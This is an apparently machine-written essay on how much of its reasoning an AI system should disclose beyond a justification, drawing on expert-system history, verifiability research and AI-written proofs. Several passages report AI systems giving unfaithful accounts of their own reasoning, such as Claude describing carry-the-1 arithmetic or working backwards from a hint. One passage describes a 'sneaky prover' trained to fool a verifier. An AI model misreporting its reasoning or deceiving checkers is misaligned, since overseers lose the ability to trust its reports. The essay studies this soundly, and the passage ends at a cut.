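# How much of its problem-solving an AI system should disclose beyond what justifies its answer

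## Answers, justifications and reasoning traces

When an AI system solves a problem, it settles on a method, drops others and checks some of its results. Many current systems also write a long working text that the person who asked may never see. Few people dispute that a reader needs some way to judge whether the answer is right. The disagreement is over how much else the system should disclose: why it took the steps it took, what it tried and gave up, and the working text itself. A simple arithmetic problem can illustrate the options.

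Suppose someone asks a system to factor 8051, and it answers 83 × 97. Multiplying the two numbers is a complete justification, and anyone can do it. (If the question was about prime factors, the reader must also check that 2, 3, 5 and 7 divide neither number.) But the multiplication doesn't show how to find 83 and 97. The system first considered trial division, which means dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until a prime goes in evenly, but abandoned it. Trial division would have worked eventually, after failing on all 22 primes below 83. The system then looked for a square just above 8051. The nearest is 90² = 8100, which is too big by 49, and 49 is itself a square. So 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7).

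The system could pass on more or less of this:

| Level of disclosure | What the reader gets for 8051 |
| --- | --- |
| Answer | 83 × 97 |
| Justification | The answer, plus the check that 83 × 97 = 8051 |
| Selective process report | Also the difference of squares, and perhaps a line on why the system dropped trial division |
| Whole trace | Everything the system wrote while working, false starts and repeated checks included |

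A selective process report leaves the most room for choice about what to include. It might explain that the system tried squares first on 8051 because that method is quick when the two factors are close together. For 8057, which is 7 × 1151, the search for squares runs through 490 candidates, while trial division finds a factor at the fourth prime. Someone who only wants the factors of 8051 doesn't need this explanation, but it would help someone choose a method for other numbers.

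Whether a step belongs to the justification or only to the process also depends on the question. One way to show that 8053 is prime is to divide it by each of the 24 primes up to 89 and find that none divides it evenly. Those failed divisions are the whole justification, whereas for 8051 they count as an abandoned path.

Factoring 8051 is an unusually easy case because checking the answer takes much less work than finding it. Readers can't check a medical diagnosis or a forecast by multiplying. The justification for these consists of evidence and argument that fall short of proof, and a reader may reasonably wonder how the system came by them.

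### Three kinds of text about an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Developers turn such a model into a reasoning model by training it to write its working before its answer. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) describes how this works in GPT-OSS, a model anyone can download and inspect. The model writes a marker that opens a working channel, then ordinary text, then another marker that opens the answer. The surrounding software sends the two stretches of text to different places.

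A reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the working text a model writes before its answer and can therefore draw on when answering. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, describes Claude using the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon those that don't hold up. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the corresponding guide for its GPT models, gives the trace's length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

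A trace summary is a shorter text based on the trace. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer users a summary and withhold the raw trace. At Anthropic, a different model from the one that solved the problem writes the summary. How much a summary adds to the justification varies a lot. Anthropic's sample question asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary is three lines of Euclid's algorithm (divide, keep the remainder, repeat) ending in 21, so it also justifies the answer. OpenAI's sample question asks for the capital of France. The summary runs to more than 70 words, most of them about tone, and gives no evidence that the capital is Paris. It does disclose a trivial idea the model dropped, which was to add a hint of the city's charm to the six-word answer.

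An after-the-fact explanation is one the model writes when its answer is already fixed, such as a reply to the user's question "How did you find 83 and 97?" Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that this reply comes from another run of the model, which produces text that fits the request but has no access to the internal states that produced the original answer. He argues that asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt does not help, because the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism that produced the answer.

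Sarkar wrote before reasoning models came into wide use. A model that can reread its own trace has a better basis for explaining how it reached an answer, but the trace is not always available. In OpenAI's illustration of a multi-turn conversation, the system keeps the questions and answers but discards the reasoning tokens. A model asked about its method might therefore reply that it divided by one prime after another until it came to 83. The method is sensible and the answer correct, but this would be a false account of what the model did.

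### Faithful and plausible

An account of how a system reached its answer is faithful if it states what actually led to that answer. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Published definitions are similar. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues asked whether a model's stated reasoning faithfully explains how it actually answers the question. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) counts an explanation as plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding".

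Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, split faithfulness into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: the stated steps make a difference, so that if someone could replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step fails.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from some unstated factor.
- Completeness: the text leaves out nothing that was critical to the answer.
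- Soundness: the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as logic or, in a legal matter, the law.

Barez and colleagues ask for an account of only those internal computations that mattered. Soundness is an odd condition for them to include, because they concede that it cannot be a strict requirement, since a model may itself reason badly, yet they call all four conditions jointly necessary. The concession seems right, because an accurate account of a bad argument is faithful, and a reader who received a tidied-up version would lose the chance to spot the mistake.

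The best-known example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation involves simple addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers found two parallel paths inside the model, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit, which combined to give 95. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. Most readers would readily accept that explanation, but it does not match what the researchers found.

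The same sum shows how a text could be faithful but implausible. A schoolteacher would probably take an accurate account for guesswork, because it would go roughly like this: a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is somewhere in the nineties, and a 6 plus a 9 ends in 5, so the answer is 95.

The evidence about the two paths is also limited. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the case, studies the model through a more readable but imperfect copy and reports satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The researchers test findings by suppressing the relevant features in the real model and checking whether its output changes as the copy predicts.

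Carrying the 1 was an after-the-fact explanation, but reasoning traces can be wrong in the same way. When Claude was given a cosine too hard to calculate and a hint about the result, it sometimes wrote intermediate steps that worked backwards from the hint. When it found the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones. People's explanations can also differ from how they actually decided. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), which is about using language models to explain human choices, cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. Wang concludes that a plausible rationale shows an ability to produce rationales, and that claiming to have found the source of a decision requires separate evidence.

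### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have an older pair of terms for finding a result and defending it, the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification". Reichenbach (1938) introduced them in *Experience and Prediction*. He observed that real thinking, even in great scientists, is vague, skips steps and almost never follows the order logic prescribes. He wanted the theory of knowledge to leave that process to psychology and study a "rational reconstruction" instead, a consistent chain of steps that could justifiably replace the real ones. He gave the example of a mathematician, whose way of finding a theorem belongs to the context of discovery and whose way of presenting it to the public belongs, very nearly, to the context of justification. For 8051, searching for a nearby square is part of discovery and the multiplication is part of justification. Karl Popper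 drew the line more sharply. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he says that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge.

A standard objection is that the line between discovery and justification is not always sharp. In the 8051 example, 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) is both how the system found the factors and a proof that they are factors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bacon and Newton expected a good method to both produce new knowledge and validate it. The opposite view, that an idea's merit does not depend on how someone arrived at it, became widely accepted only in the 19th century. *On Reichenbach's Distinction Between "Context of Discovery" and "Context of Justification"* sums up the later criticism as a charge that Reichenbach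 was one-sided, because he underrated what the two contexts have in common as parts of scientific knowledge. One response is Paul Hoyningen-Huene's "lean" version of the distinction, which Aufrecht (2018) discusses in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*. It treats the contexts as two questions about a claim, how someone came to accept it and whether it is justified. Aufrecht argues that this is not what Reichenbach meant, because his reconstructions describe scientists' actual arguments and may contain their logical errors. She also doubts that the distinction has any single agreed meaning. The lean version is enough for AI systems, because it keeps the two questions apart without ruling out that an answer to one could help with the other.

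### The question, and who asks it

The question is whether a system that has given a person an answer, and what they need to judge that it is right, should also report how it reached the answer, and if so, how much of that process it should report. Where no full justification exists, as with the diagnosis or the forecast, there is also the question of whether a process report can make up part of the shortfall.

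The least demanding view is that an AI system need only disclose the justification for its answer. Some people also want it to explain why it chose its steps, because a reader can check every line of a proof and still not understand why anyone would approach the problem that way. Others want to see the abandoned attempts too, because a result from the fortieth attempt may deserve less confidence than the same result from the first. The most demanding view is that users should see the whole trace, since otherwise someone else decides what they find out. The dispute is partly factual, concerning whether the route to an answer is evidence about the answer and whether people judge better when they can read about that route. People also disagree about what users are entitled to, legally or otherwise, and whether an account of the process must describe the one the system actually used.

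It matters a good deal who is asking. At least five kinds of reader may want a process report, for different purposes:

- A user who has to act on the answer wants to know whether to rely on it and, if it is wrong, what to fix. Sarkar argues that an account of the model's workings is often beside the point here. Someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula is better off with an explanation of the formula.
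- A learner wants to solve the next problem unaided, which for 8051 means finding out when a nearby square is worth a try. An explanation composed afterwards can serve perfectly well, provided the mathematics is sound.
- A fellow researcher wants to build on the work without repeating its dead ends, and to know how many attempts lie behind the one on show.
- A person affected by a decision, say someone whose loan application a bank has turned down, wants to know what the decision turned on, so as to contest it or to apply again with a better chance.
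- An auditor wants to find out whether the system works the way its operator claims, and for that purpose a plausible invention can be worse than silence. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while the car's written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the written reasoning would go looking for the wrong fault.

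## The view that what supports the answer is enough

The argument for reporting only an answer and its justification goes like this:

1. Someone who receives an answer has to decide whether to accept it.
2. A good justification settles that.
3. An account of the search takes time to read, and it can make a wrong answer look better than it is.
4. A report should leave out text that costs the reader something and doesn't help with the decision.

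This argument applies to a reader who wants only the factors of 8051. Once she has multiplied 83 by 97, reading how the system used nearby squares to find them can't make her any surer. The argument covers only what goes into the report, so a company can accept it and still keep the working on file for its engineers and auditors, who have other decisions to make.

The view fits the learner less well, since she may accept the answer at once and still want the method. A defender can say that she is asking a different question, how to factor numbers like 8051, and that the method is the answer. That reply is fair, but it depends on the system knowing which question she meant.

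This view depends mostly on the claim that a good justification settles whether to accept the answer. The claim clearly holds for factoring, but it is much less clear for a diagnosis.

### An account rebuilt for the user

The view is older than language models. In the 1970s and 1980s programmers built expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Many explained a conclusion by listing the rules they had used. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, traces the practice to MYCIN, a medical program. Its users could ask how it had reached a conclusion, a feature that grew out of a debugging aid.

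The lists of rules made poor explanations. They could overwhelm the user, and some of the rules had nothing to do with the subject, because programmers had added them for bookkeeping or speed. The lists also left out the reasons behind the rules, which a doctor would want. For example, MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under seven because the drug discolours young children's teeth, but the program could apply the rule without that reason, and its record of steps didn't include it. So a complete and accurate record of what a system did can still fail to justify the result. Southwick judges an explanation by whether it equips the user to act on the conclusion or refute it.

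In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) concluded that traces of a system's reasoning suit the engineers who maintain it far better than the people who use it. They argued that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the actual reasoning substantially and add further knowledge to support the result. They therefore treated explaining as a separate problem. In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) describes a program that follows a line of reasoning to its answer and a separate process that then constructs a line of explanation for the user, which may contain information the program never used.

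Wick thought the rebuilt account could be the better one. If the program's strategy is too complicated for a particular user, the explainer can substitute a approach the user understands. He also pointed out that human experts do something similar. They can't recall many details of how they solved a problem, so they combine what they remember with other knowledge, from textbooks for example. Wick suggested that the freedom to do this may be part of why human explanations are so good. That is a conjecture, and people's fluent explanations of their own decisions can be wrong. But the errors matter less when the expert is giving reasons to believe the answer, rather than claiming to remember how she got it.

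Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, went further and ignored the trace. Their program, RIETO, draws on textbooks, past cases and human experts to explain plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. In their sample session, a user asks why the plan calls for a size 15 cutting insert. RIETO replies with the rule that cuts with a medium chip section need a square insert of that size, and names a textbook when the user asks for the source. It could give the same reply about a plan an engineer had drawn up by hand.

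Kühn and Birk ask whether this deceives the user, who may assume that the rule on the screen produced the plan. They accept this objection for system developers, who need the real trace to verify that the program works correctly. For everyone else, they argue, whether the explanation matches the planner's reasoning matters less than how close the plan and the explanation each come to the solution that works best in practice. An explainer that works independently can even reach a different result from the planner. When all the applicable rules in its knowledge base support a different value, RIETO displays a message that it can't justify the plan's value, and lists those rules.

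This independence is weaker than it sounds. When a user asks why the plan has a certain value, RIETO looks for rules that agree with the plan, and if it finds even one, it doesn't show the rules that disagree. Kühn and Birk acknowledge this bias. To see the contrary rules, the user has to ask either why the plan doesn't use a specific alternative or which rules apply to the point. A mediocre plan could therefore look well supported to a user who asked only the first question.

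### Explanations that let people check

By the 2020s, researchers had run many experiments on whether explanations help people use an AI system's advice, but the results were confusing. Fok and Weld (2023) tried to explain these results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They proposed that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them check the system's recommendation.

Their main example is a maze. If the system answers only that there is a way through, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws its path, she can trace it and accept the answer if the path never crosses a wall. If it does cross one, she can still solve the maze herself. The check is the same whether the system found the path at once or after many dead ends.

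When answers are this easy to check, even a bad system is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 80% of the time on her own, and a system that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let her recognise its correct answers. She accepts those and works out the other 90% herself, so her expected score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

The standard in this work is complementary performance, which means that the person and the system together do better than either does alone. Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from 25 papers:

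| Did the explanation let people check? | Results | Complementary performance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but also with only the recommendation and a confidence score |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

Of the five successes, two involved factual questions, one was maze solving, and two were multiple-choice tests with interactive explanations.

Such a clean split deserves some suspicion. Fok and Weld were sorting published studies, so they could have known each outcome before judging whether the explanation allowed checking. Some of their judgements are debatable, such as counting written rationales for logical-reasoning problems as uncheckable. There are only five successes, and the tasks differ in much more than their explanations. In 17 of the 21 failures, the explanation consisted of feature importance, or how much each word or number influenced a prediction. That reveals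 very little about the system's process, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a readable account of what a system tried would help.

The mechanism they describe is more persuasive than the tally. They compare two explanations that each highlight a passage of text. In one, the system says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so, which is enough for a reader to verify the answer. In the other, the system calls a film review positive and highlights a remark about wonderful special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlight may accurately show why the system made its mistake, but a reader who looks only at the highlight will probably make the same one.

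Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can use it to verify the answer. An unfaithful explanation that allows this is enough. They grant that faithful explanations help with debugging and may help people learn over time what a system is good at. The second concession matters a lot for someone who consults the same system every day.

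### Writing answers for the person who checks

Some current systems separate the search from the report, much as Wick and Thompson proposed. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj et al., 2026) describes a system that searches large document collections for findings that nobody thought to ask about. An explorer agent investigates a hypothesis and may revise it. When the explorer has a finding that is interesting, novel and surprising enough, an independent verifier goes back to the same sources and scores how well the evidence supports it. If the score is too low, the explorer tries again using the verifier's comments.

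The finding that survives is usually short and hard to understand without the preceding exchange. Nomad therefore adds a step that uses the explorer's full trace and citations to write a self-contained report for the user. The user also sees scores for the report's quality and reliability.

The trace is raw material for Nomad's findings, and a reader can follow a citation to a World Health Organization report without seeing it. But the citation may show only that the source contains the figure. Nomad selects findings partly because they are surprising and may revise one several times before it passes. Failed attempts can affect how much confidence a finding deserves. The verifier also uses the same sources as the explorer, so it can catch a claim that the documents don't support more easily than a mistake in the documents.

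Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They first showed that training a model only to get the right answer can make its written solutions harder to check. They then set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. They rewarded the prover in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier. They retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

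The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. People checking solutions under time pressure, none of whom had taken part in the training, became more accurate on the helpful prover's work but less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The same method that makes good solutions easier to check can produce bad solutions that are harder to catch, so a developer has to be sure which prover it is releasing.

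Nomad runs its verifier while the system is in use, rather than relying on training alone. In research mathematics, the verifier is often a program. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay by the mathematician Gamburd (2026), argues that the most important reward in training AI systems for mathematics is now the verdict of a proof checker. How readable a proof is doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts it.

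### A verified proof, whoever found it

Mathematics is the best case for the view, because a justification there can be complete. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs in such detail that a program can check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem holds whether the proof came from a person, a machine or a lucky accident. Other mathematicians can start using the result, and people who want to understand it can study the proof later, already knowing that it works. They still need to check that the formal statement in Lean matches the original question, since the program can't do that.

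A recent case tests how far mathematicians will take this view. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. According to Gamburd, about ten thousand software agents produced it in 88 hours. The text is 166 pages long and is backed by 616,000 lines of Lean code. When Gamburd wrote about it soon afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the full text.

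On the view that a justification is enough, this was already an achievement on the day of release, and the explanation could wait. A partial precedent is the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map), which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a computer that checked nearly two thousand configurations. Haken later said the computer could print the whole proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, but asked who wanted to see it. In that case, though, people had devised the strategy and could explain it to each other.

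Gamburd does not object to machine-checked proofs as such. He endorses Henri Poincaré's point, made more than a century ago, that a reasoning machine is valuable because it has no intuition and so can't rely on unstated assumptions. But he says such a certificate shows only that the proof works, not why the theorem is true. He thinks people can presumably still read the 166 pages, but he expects AI systems to produce proofs before long that nobody could understand in a lifetime. In that case, the promised explanation might never come.

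Gamburd's objection doesn't obviously call for a history of the search. He contrasts OpenAI's proof with slightly earlier related work that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster did with machine assistance. Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call, and Gamburd considers a proof that someone can explain like that fully legible "whatever helped to find it". An explanation rebuilt after the fact would presumably satisfy him too, if it conveyed why the theorem holds. But he also quotes Poincaré as saying that to understand a theory one must also consider the reasons that led to it, which is closer to a demand to know why someone chose the steps in the proof.

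Mathematicians also disagree about what a proof is for. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) calls for action on the challenges that AI poses for mathematical research. According to Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* (2026), some respondents thought that researchers should embrace the technology for the opportunities it creates, while others thought the declaration too mild. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Dahlgren recalls an interview in which Olga Paris-Romaskevich considers whether she would do mathematics alone on a desert island and answers that she does it to share it with other people who do mathematics. For someone like her, a certificate that nobody understands lacks much of what makes a proof valuable. She can still learn from it that the theorem is true, and the argument for disclosing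 only a justification requires no more than that.

### Where checking is as hard as solving

Outside mathematics, complete justifications are rare. Fok and Weld themselves say that answers to most tasks can't be checked easily, whatever explanation comes with them. Even in their maze example, a path that runs through a wall shows that the system made a mistake, but not that the maze has no solution.

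Fok and Weld also describe a harder maze with three exits, and ask which is nearest. The system names one and draws the path to it. The reader can see that the path is open, but not whether the other exits are farther away. Fok and Weld conjecture that the explanation would help again if the system drew the shortest path to each exit. Defenders of the view can argue similarly that when the justification doesn't settle a hard question, the reader needs more evidence. A record of the system's search would mostly give her more to read without helping her check the answer.

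Strictly speaking, three paths aren't enough either, because the reader has to trust that each one is the shortest to its exit. More evidence can close this gap too. Suppose the system writes a number on every square, with 0 at the entrance, so that a single step never changes the number by more than 1. Then nobody can reach a square numbered 40 in fewer than 40 steps. If the path to the recommended exit takes 40 steps and the other exits have higher numbers, the recommendation is right. But the reader has to check every pair of neighbouring squares, and she could probably solve the maze herself in that time. Reading time counts against a long justification just as it counts against a process report.

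Evidence can support a forecast but can't prove it. Suppose a system tells a manager that there is a 70% chance of a supplier missing a deadline. She can't verify the figure, even after the deadline, because a late delivery is compatible with both 70% and 30%. But she can make good use of the supplier's past record, the state of its current orders, and how often events that the system rated at 70% have happened. None of this information describes how the system arrived at its number. Fok and Weld similarly recommend judging reliance on advice as reasonable when the advice comes from whichever party is more likely to be right, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

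Medical advice is easier to check than a forecast, at least for a doctor, who can look at the test results, the guidelines and the findings that count against other diagnoses. Those findings are part of the justification, though they may look like an account of abandoned paths, just as the failed divisions were part of the justification for calling 8053 prime. A patient can check much less and may have to rely on the doctor or on the system's track record.

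Strategic choices are harder still, because there may be no demonstrably correct answer to check. Fok and Weld mention a different design for such decisions, in which the system presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one. This may stop people from fixing on the first suggestion they see, though it takes more effort. The answer then becomes material for the user's decision, and the report leaves out the system's own preference and how it formed that preference.

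One of Fok and Weld's examples still poses a problem for this view. A system diagnoses lung cancer from a scan, and its explanation highlights an artefact outside the lung. The doctor learns something about the system's process that gives her good reason to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think explanations seldom help in this way. A system can make a bad decision for a credible reason or reach the right diagnosis for a bad one, so the doctor still has to read the scan from scratch.

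A defender might add that the doctor could have found the fault by asking for evidence, since an artefact outside the lung is no evidence of cancer. That works if the system gives the evidence it actually used. A system that is free to construct a new justification might instead point to a faint shadow inside the lung. The shadow may be a good reason to suspect cancer, so the doctor would have no warning that the system had based its diagnosis on something else.

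## The view that the choice of steps should be explained

At most points in a problem, many steps are valid but few help. A justification shows only that the chosen steps are valid. A reader who wants to adapt the solution to a slightly different problem, or solve the next one herself, also needs to know why those steps were worth trying. For example, she can check that 83 × 97 = 8051 without learning how to factor 8057.

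On this view, a system should explain why it chose each step that would otherwise puzzle the reader. These explanations would disclose much less than a record of everything it tried.

### The order of MYCIN's questions

Doctors using the medical program MYCIN answered questions about a patient and could type WHY in response to any of them. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of Clancey's 1983 article, reproduces a consultation in which one question is whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The doctor types WHY, and the reply is that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. After a second WHY, the reply is that this bears on whether he has received corticosteroids, and after a third, that steroids bear on which organisms are causing his meningitis. Each reply gives the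 rule in use and the goal it serves.

But the doctor couldn't find out why MYCIN asked its questions in that order. Clancey traced this to two features of the program.

One example is the order of conditions within a rule. In applying the steroids rule, MYCIN checked that the infection was meningitis and, two conditions later, that it was bacterial. Logically, the conditions could have come in any order, but this one followed a sensible plan to settle the general category of disease before the specific one. The program contained no statement of that plan.

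The other was the order of the rules themselves. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried all of them in numerical order, and they were numbered in the order people had entered them. Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and rule 543 concerns steroids, so a faithful answer to "Why ask about alcoholism first?" would have been that 535 is less than 543, which would have been no use to a medical student.

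Clancey came across the problem while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He pointed out that a student has to be able to repeat what she sees on new cases, so she needs a strategy that a person can follow. Running through every rule in numerical order isn't one. He concluded that three kinds of knowledge were missing from the rules, and used the steroids rule to illustrate them:

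- Support is the reason the rule is correct. Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.
- Structure is how findings and diseases group together. Taking steroids is one way of being a compromised host, and these bacteria are among the unusual causes of meningitis.
- Strategy is the plan that brings the rule to mind, in this case to look for facts about the patient that would widen the list of possible diagnoses.

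Knowing the support for a rule helps someone adapt it. A doctor who knows that MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children is meant to protect their teeth can break it when the infection might kill the child. Strategy and structure explain why someone would think of the steroids rule at that point in the consultation.

Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which stores its strategy separately from its medical knowledge. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a strategy of 30 tasks and 74 metarules, which are rules for choosing what to do next. None of them refers to medicine. Under one metarule, for example, the program asks about any feature that characterises the finding it is considering. NEOMYCIN records each task it starts and the metarule that started it, and uses this record to answer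 the user.

In a sample consultation with NEOMYCIN, Mary, a 42-year-old patient, has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. The program asks how severe the headache is, and the user types WHY. It replies that it is trying to characterise the data it has just obtained and develop the differential (the list of possible diagnoses), and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. If the user types WHY again, it replies that it is trying to consider any recent findings thoroughly. The user can also ask for an abstract version, which gives the general principle without mentioning the headache.

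Hasling and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a program that asks whether a patient takes any medicines. The program could explain that it asks this to find out whether she takes penicillin. It could add that it asks a general question before a specific one when possible. A student can use the second explanation with a patient for whom penicillin is irrelevant.

NEOMYCIN's explanations were also largely faithful by design, because it reported the metarules that had selected its questions. This worked only for decisions that the metarules controlled. Hasling and colleagues found that some choices still depended on functions written in ordinary program code, and they had to rewrite two of these functions as tasks before NEOMYCIN could explain them properly.

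There is less evidence that the explanations helped anyone. Hasling and colleagues started from the hypothesis that people need some idea of the problem-solving process to understand a solution, and cited medical education research in support. They report only one result from trials, which is that users need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate an explanation of strategy. They don't compare students who received these explanations with students who didn't.

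### Why this step rather than that one

Requests for reasons have no natural end, so a system that explains its choices has to decide where to stop. Clancey notes that a full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. Strategies have reasons too. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, suggests that a doctor might start with a general question because she is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare.

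Research on contrastive explanation offers a way to decide. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened rather than some particular alternative, called the foil. A good answer gives a difference between the two cases and leaves out causes they share. An AI system can answer such questions in a sentence each. If someone asks why it looked for squares near 8051 rather than using trial division, it can say that the first square it tried gave the factors, while trial division would have failed 22 times. It can leave out that squares need only simple arithmetic, because trial division does too. If asked why it started with 90² rather than 91², it can say that 90² is the first square above 8051.

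Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviewed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology for computer scientists. Miller concluded that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that they expect one or two selected causes rather than a complete list. If he is right, explaining the choice of steps need not make a report much longer.

The difficulty is knowing which alternative the reader has in mind. An experienced number theorist might wonder why the system didn't use a more powerful method, while a schoolchild might wonder why it didn't just start dividing. Wallis and Shortliffe observed that MYCIN's explanations took no account of the questioner's characteristics or aims. A system that can hold a conversation can let the reader name the alternative.

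The reader may also ask about an alternative that the system never considered. If she asks "Why not trial division?", the faithful answer is that the system didn't think of it, but she learns nothing about factoring from that. To give her a useful answer, the system has to go back after solving the problem and compare trial division with the method it used.

### Steps that come from nowhere

Mathematicians have a similar complaint about proofs. Timothy Gowers made it part of a research programme in *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* (2022), which aimed at programs that would find proofs in something like the way people do. Roughly, a proof is motivated if a reader can see how someone could have thought of each step, given the goal and what was known at the time. This also matters for programs, because there are far too many valid steps to try them all, and it helps to know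 what prompts a mathematician to try one of them.

A short example is the claim that n⁴ + 4 is never prime when n is a whole number greater than 1. A textbook proof might begin with this equation:

n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2n + 2)(n² − 2n + 2)

The reader can multiply out the right-hand side, check that both factors are greater than 1, and accept the claim. The proof is complete, but she may feel she could never have found it, because she can't see how anyone would think of those two factors.

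A motivated version would start from the goal of factoring n⁴ + 4. A difference of two squares always factors, so it makes sense to look for a square close to n⁴ + 4, as with 8051. The obvious candidate is (n² + 2)², which is n⁴ + 4n² + 4. This is too big by 4n², or (2n)², so n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2)² − (2n)², which gives the two factors.

This version also shows when the method will work for other expressions. For n⁴ + 64, the nearby square is (n² + 8)². It is too big by 16n², which is the square of 4n, so the number factors as before. For n⁴ + 9, the nearby square is (n² + 3)², which is too big by 6n². Since 6 isn't a square, the method fails, and n = 10 gives 10,009, which is prime. Someone who had seen only the textbook proof would be just as sure about n⁴ + 4, but would have to work out each of the others from scratch.

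### Proofs that AI systems write

These complaints became more pressing in 2026, as AI systems began to produce research-level proofs. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) says that AI-written mathematics often spends a long time on trivial points and rushes through or even obscures the most interesting ones. He expects this to improve. First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. In its second batch, experts judged both correctness and exposition, and at least one of four systems passed on seven of the ten problems.

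Tao also worries about proofs that are too polished. People who write proofs usually leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this "natural friction", as opposed to the artificial friction that typos and poor organisation cause. Natural friction helps readers see where to slow down. If an AI system removes both kinds, the routine and difficult steps look equally easy, and the text becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from".

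His own example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered in frustrated notes when he was younger. Working through such difficult papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and eventually he sought them out. This is one exceptional reader's experience, and other readers may have given up. Bourgain was also human, so his difficulties were probably similar to his reader's. An AI system might struggle with a long calculation that a mathematician would hand to a computer, yet easily complete a conceptual step that she finds baffling. If the system marked the steps it found difficult, she could end up concentrating on the wrong ones.

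Tao recommends that authors help readers absorb a result by describing their insights, false starts and stories from working on it. He adds that current AI tools are quite opaque about their problem-solving, especially when a company keeps their workings secret. He suggests that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear expert-level talk on it, even if a program has verified the proof. The duty to explain then falls on the people who use the system, and they may have to work out the motivation themselves.

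In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically whether AI systems choose different steps from people. They had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, Claude Opus 4.6 three times and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, they gave the model the statement, the definitions and axioms, and the earlier propositions, but not Euclid's proof. They then compared the results each proof cited with those cited in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

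They measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of results that both cite by the number that either cites. The average was about 0.68 between runs of Opus, but only 0.37 between Opus and Euclid. The models relied much more on foundations, meaning definitions and axioms, and less on propositions already proved:

| Proofs | Share of citations to foundations | Average length in words |
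| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclid, in Heath's translation | 13% | 314 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 40% | 568 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 40% | 702 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 48% | 375 |

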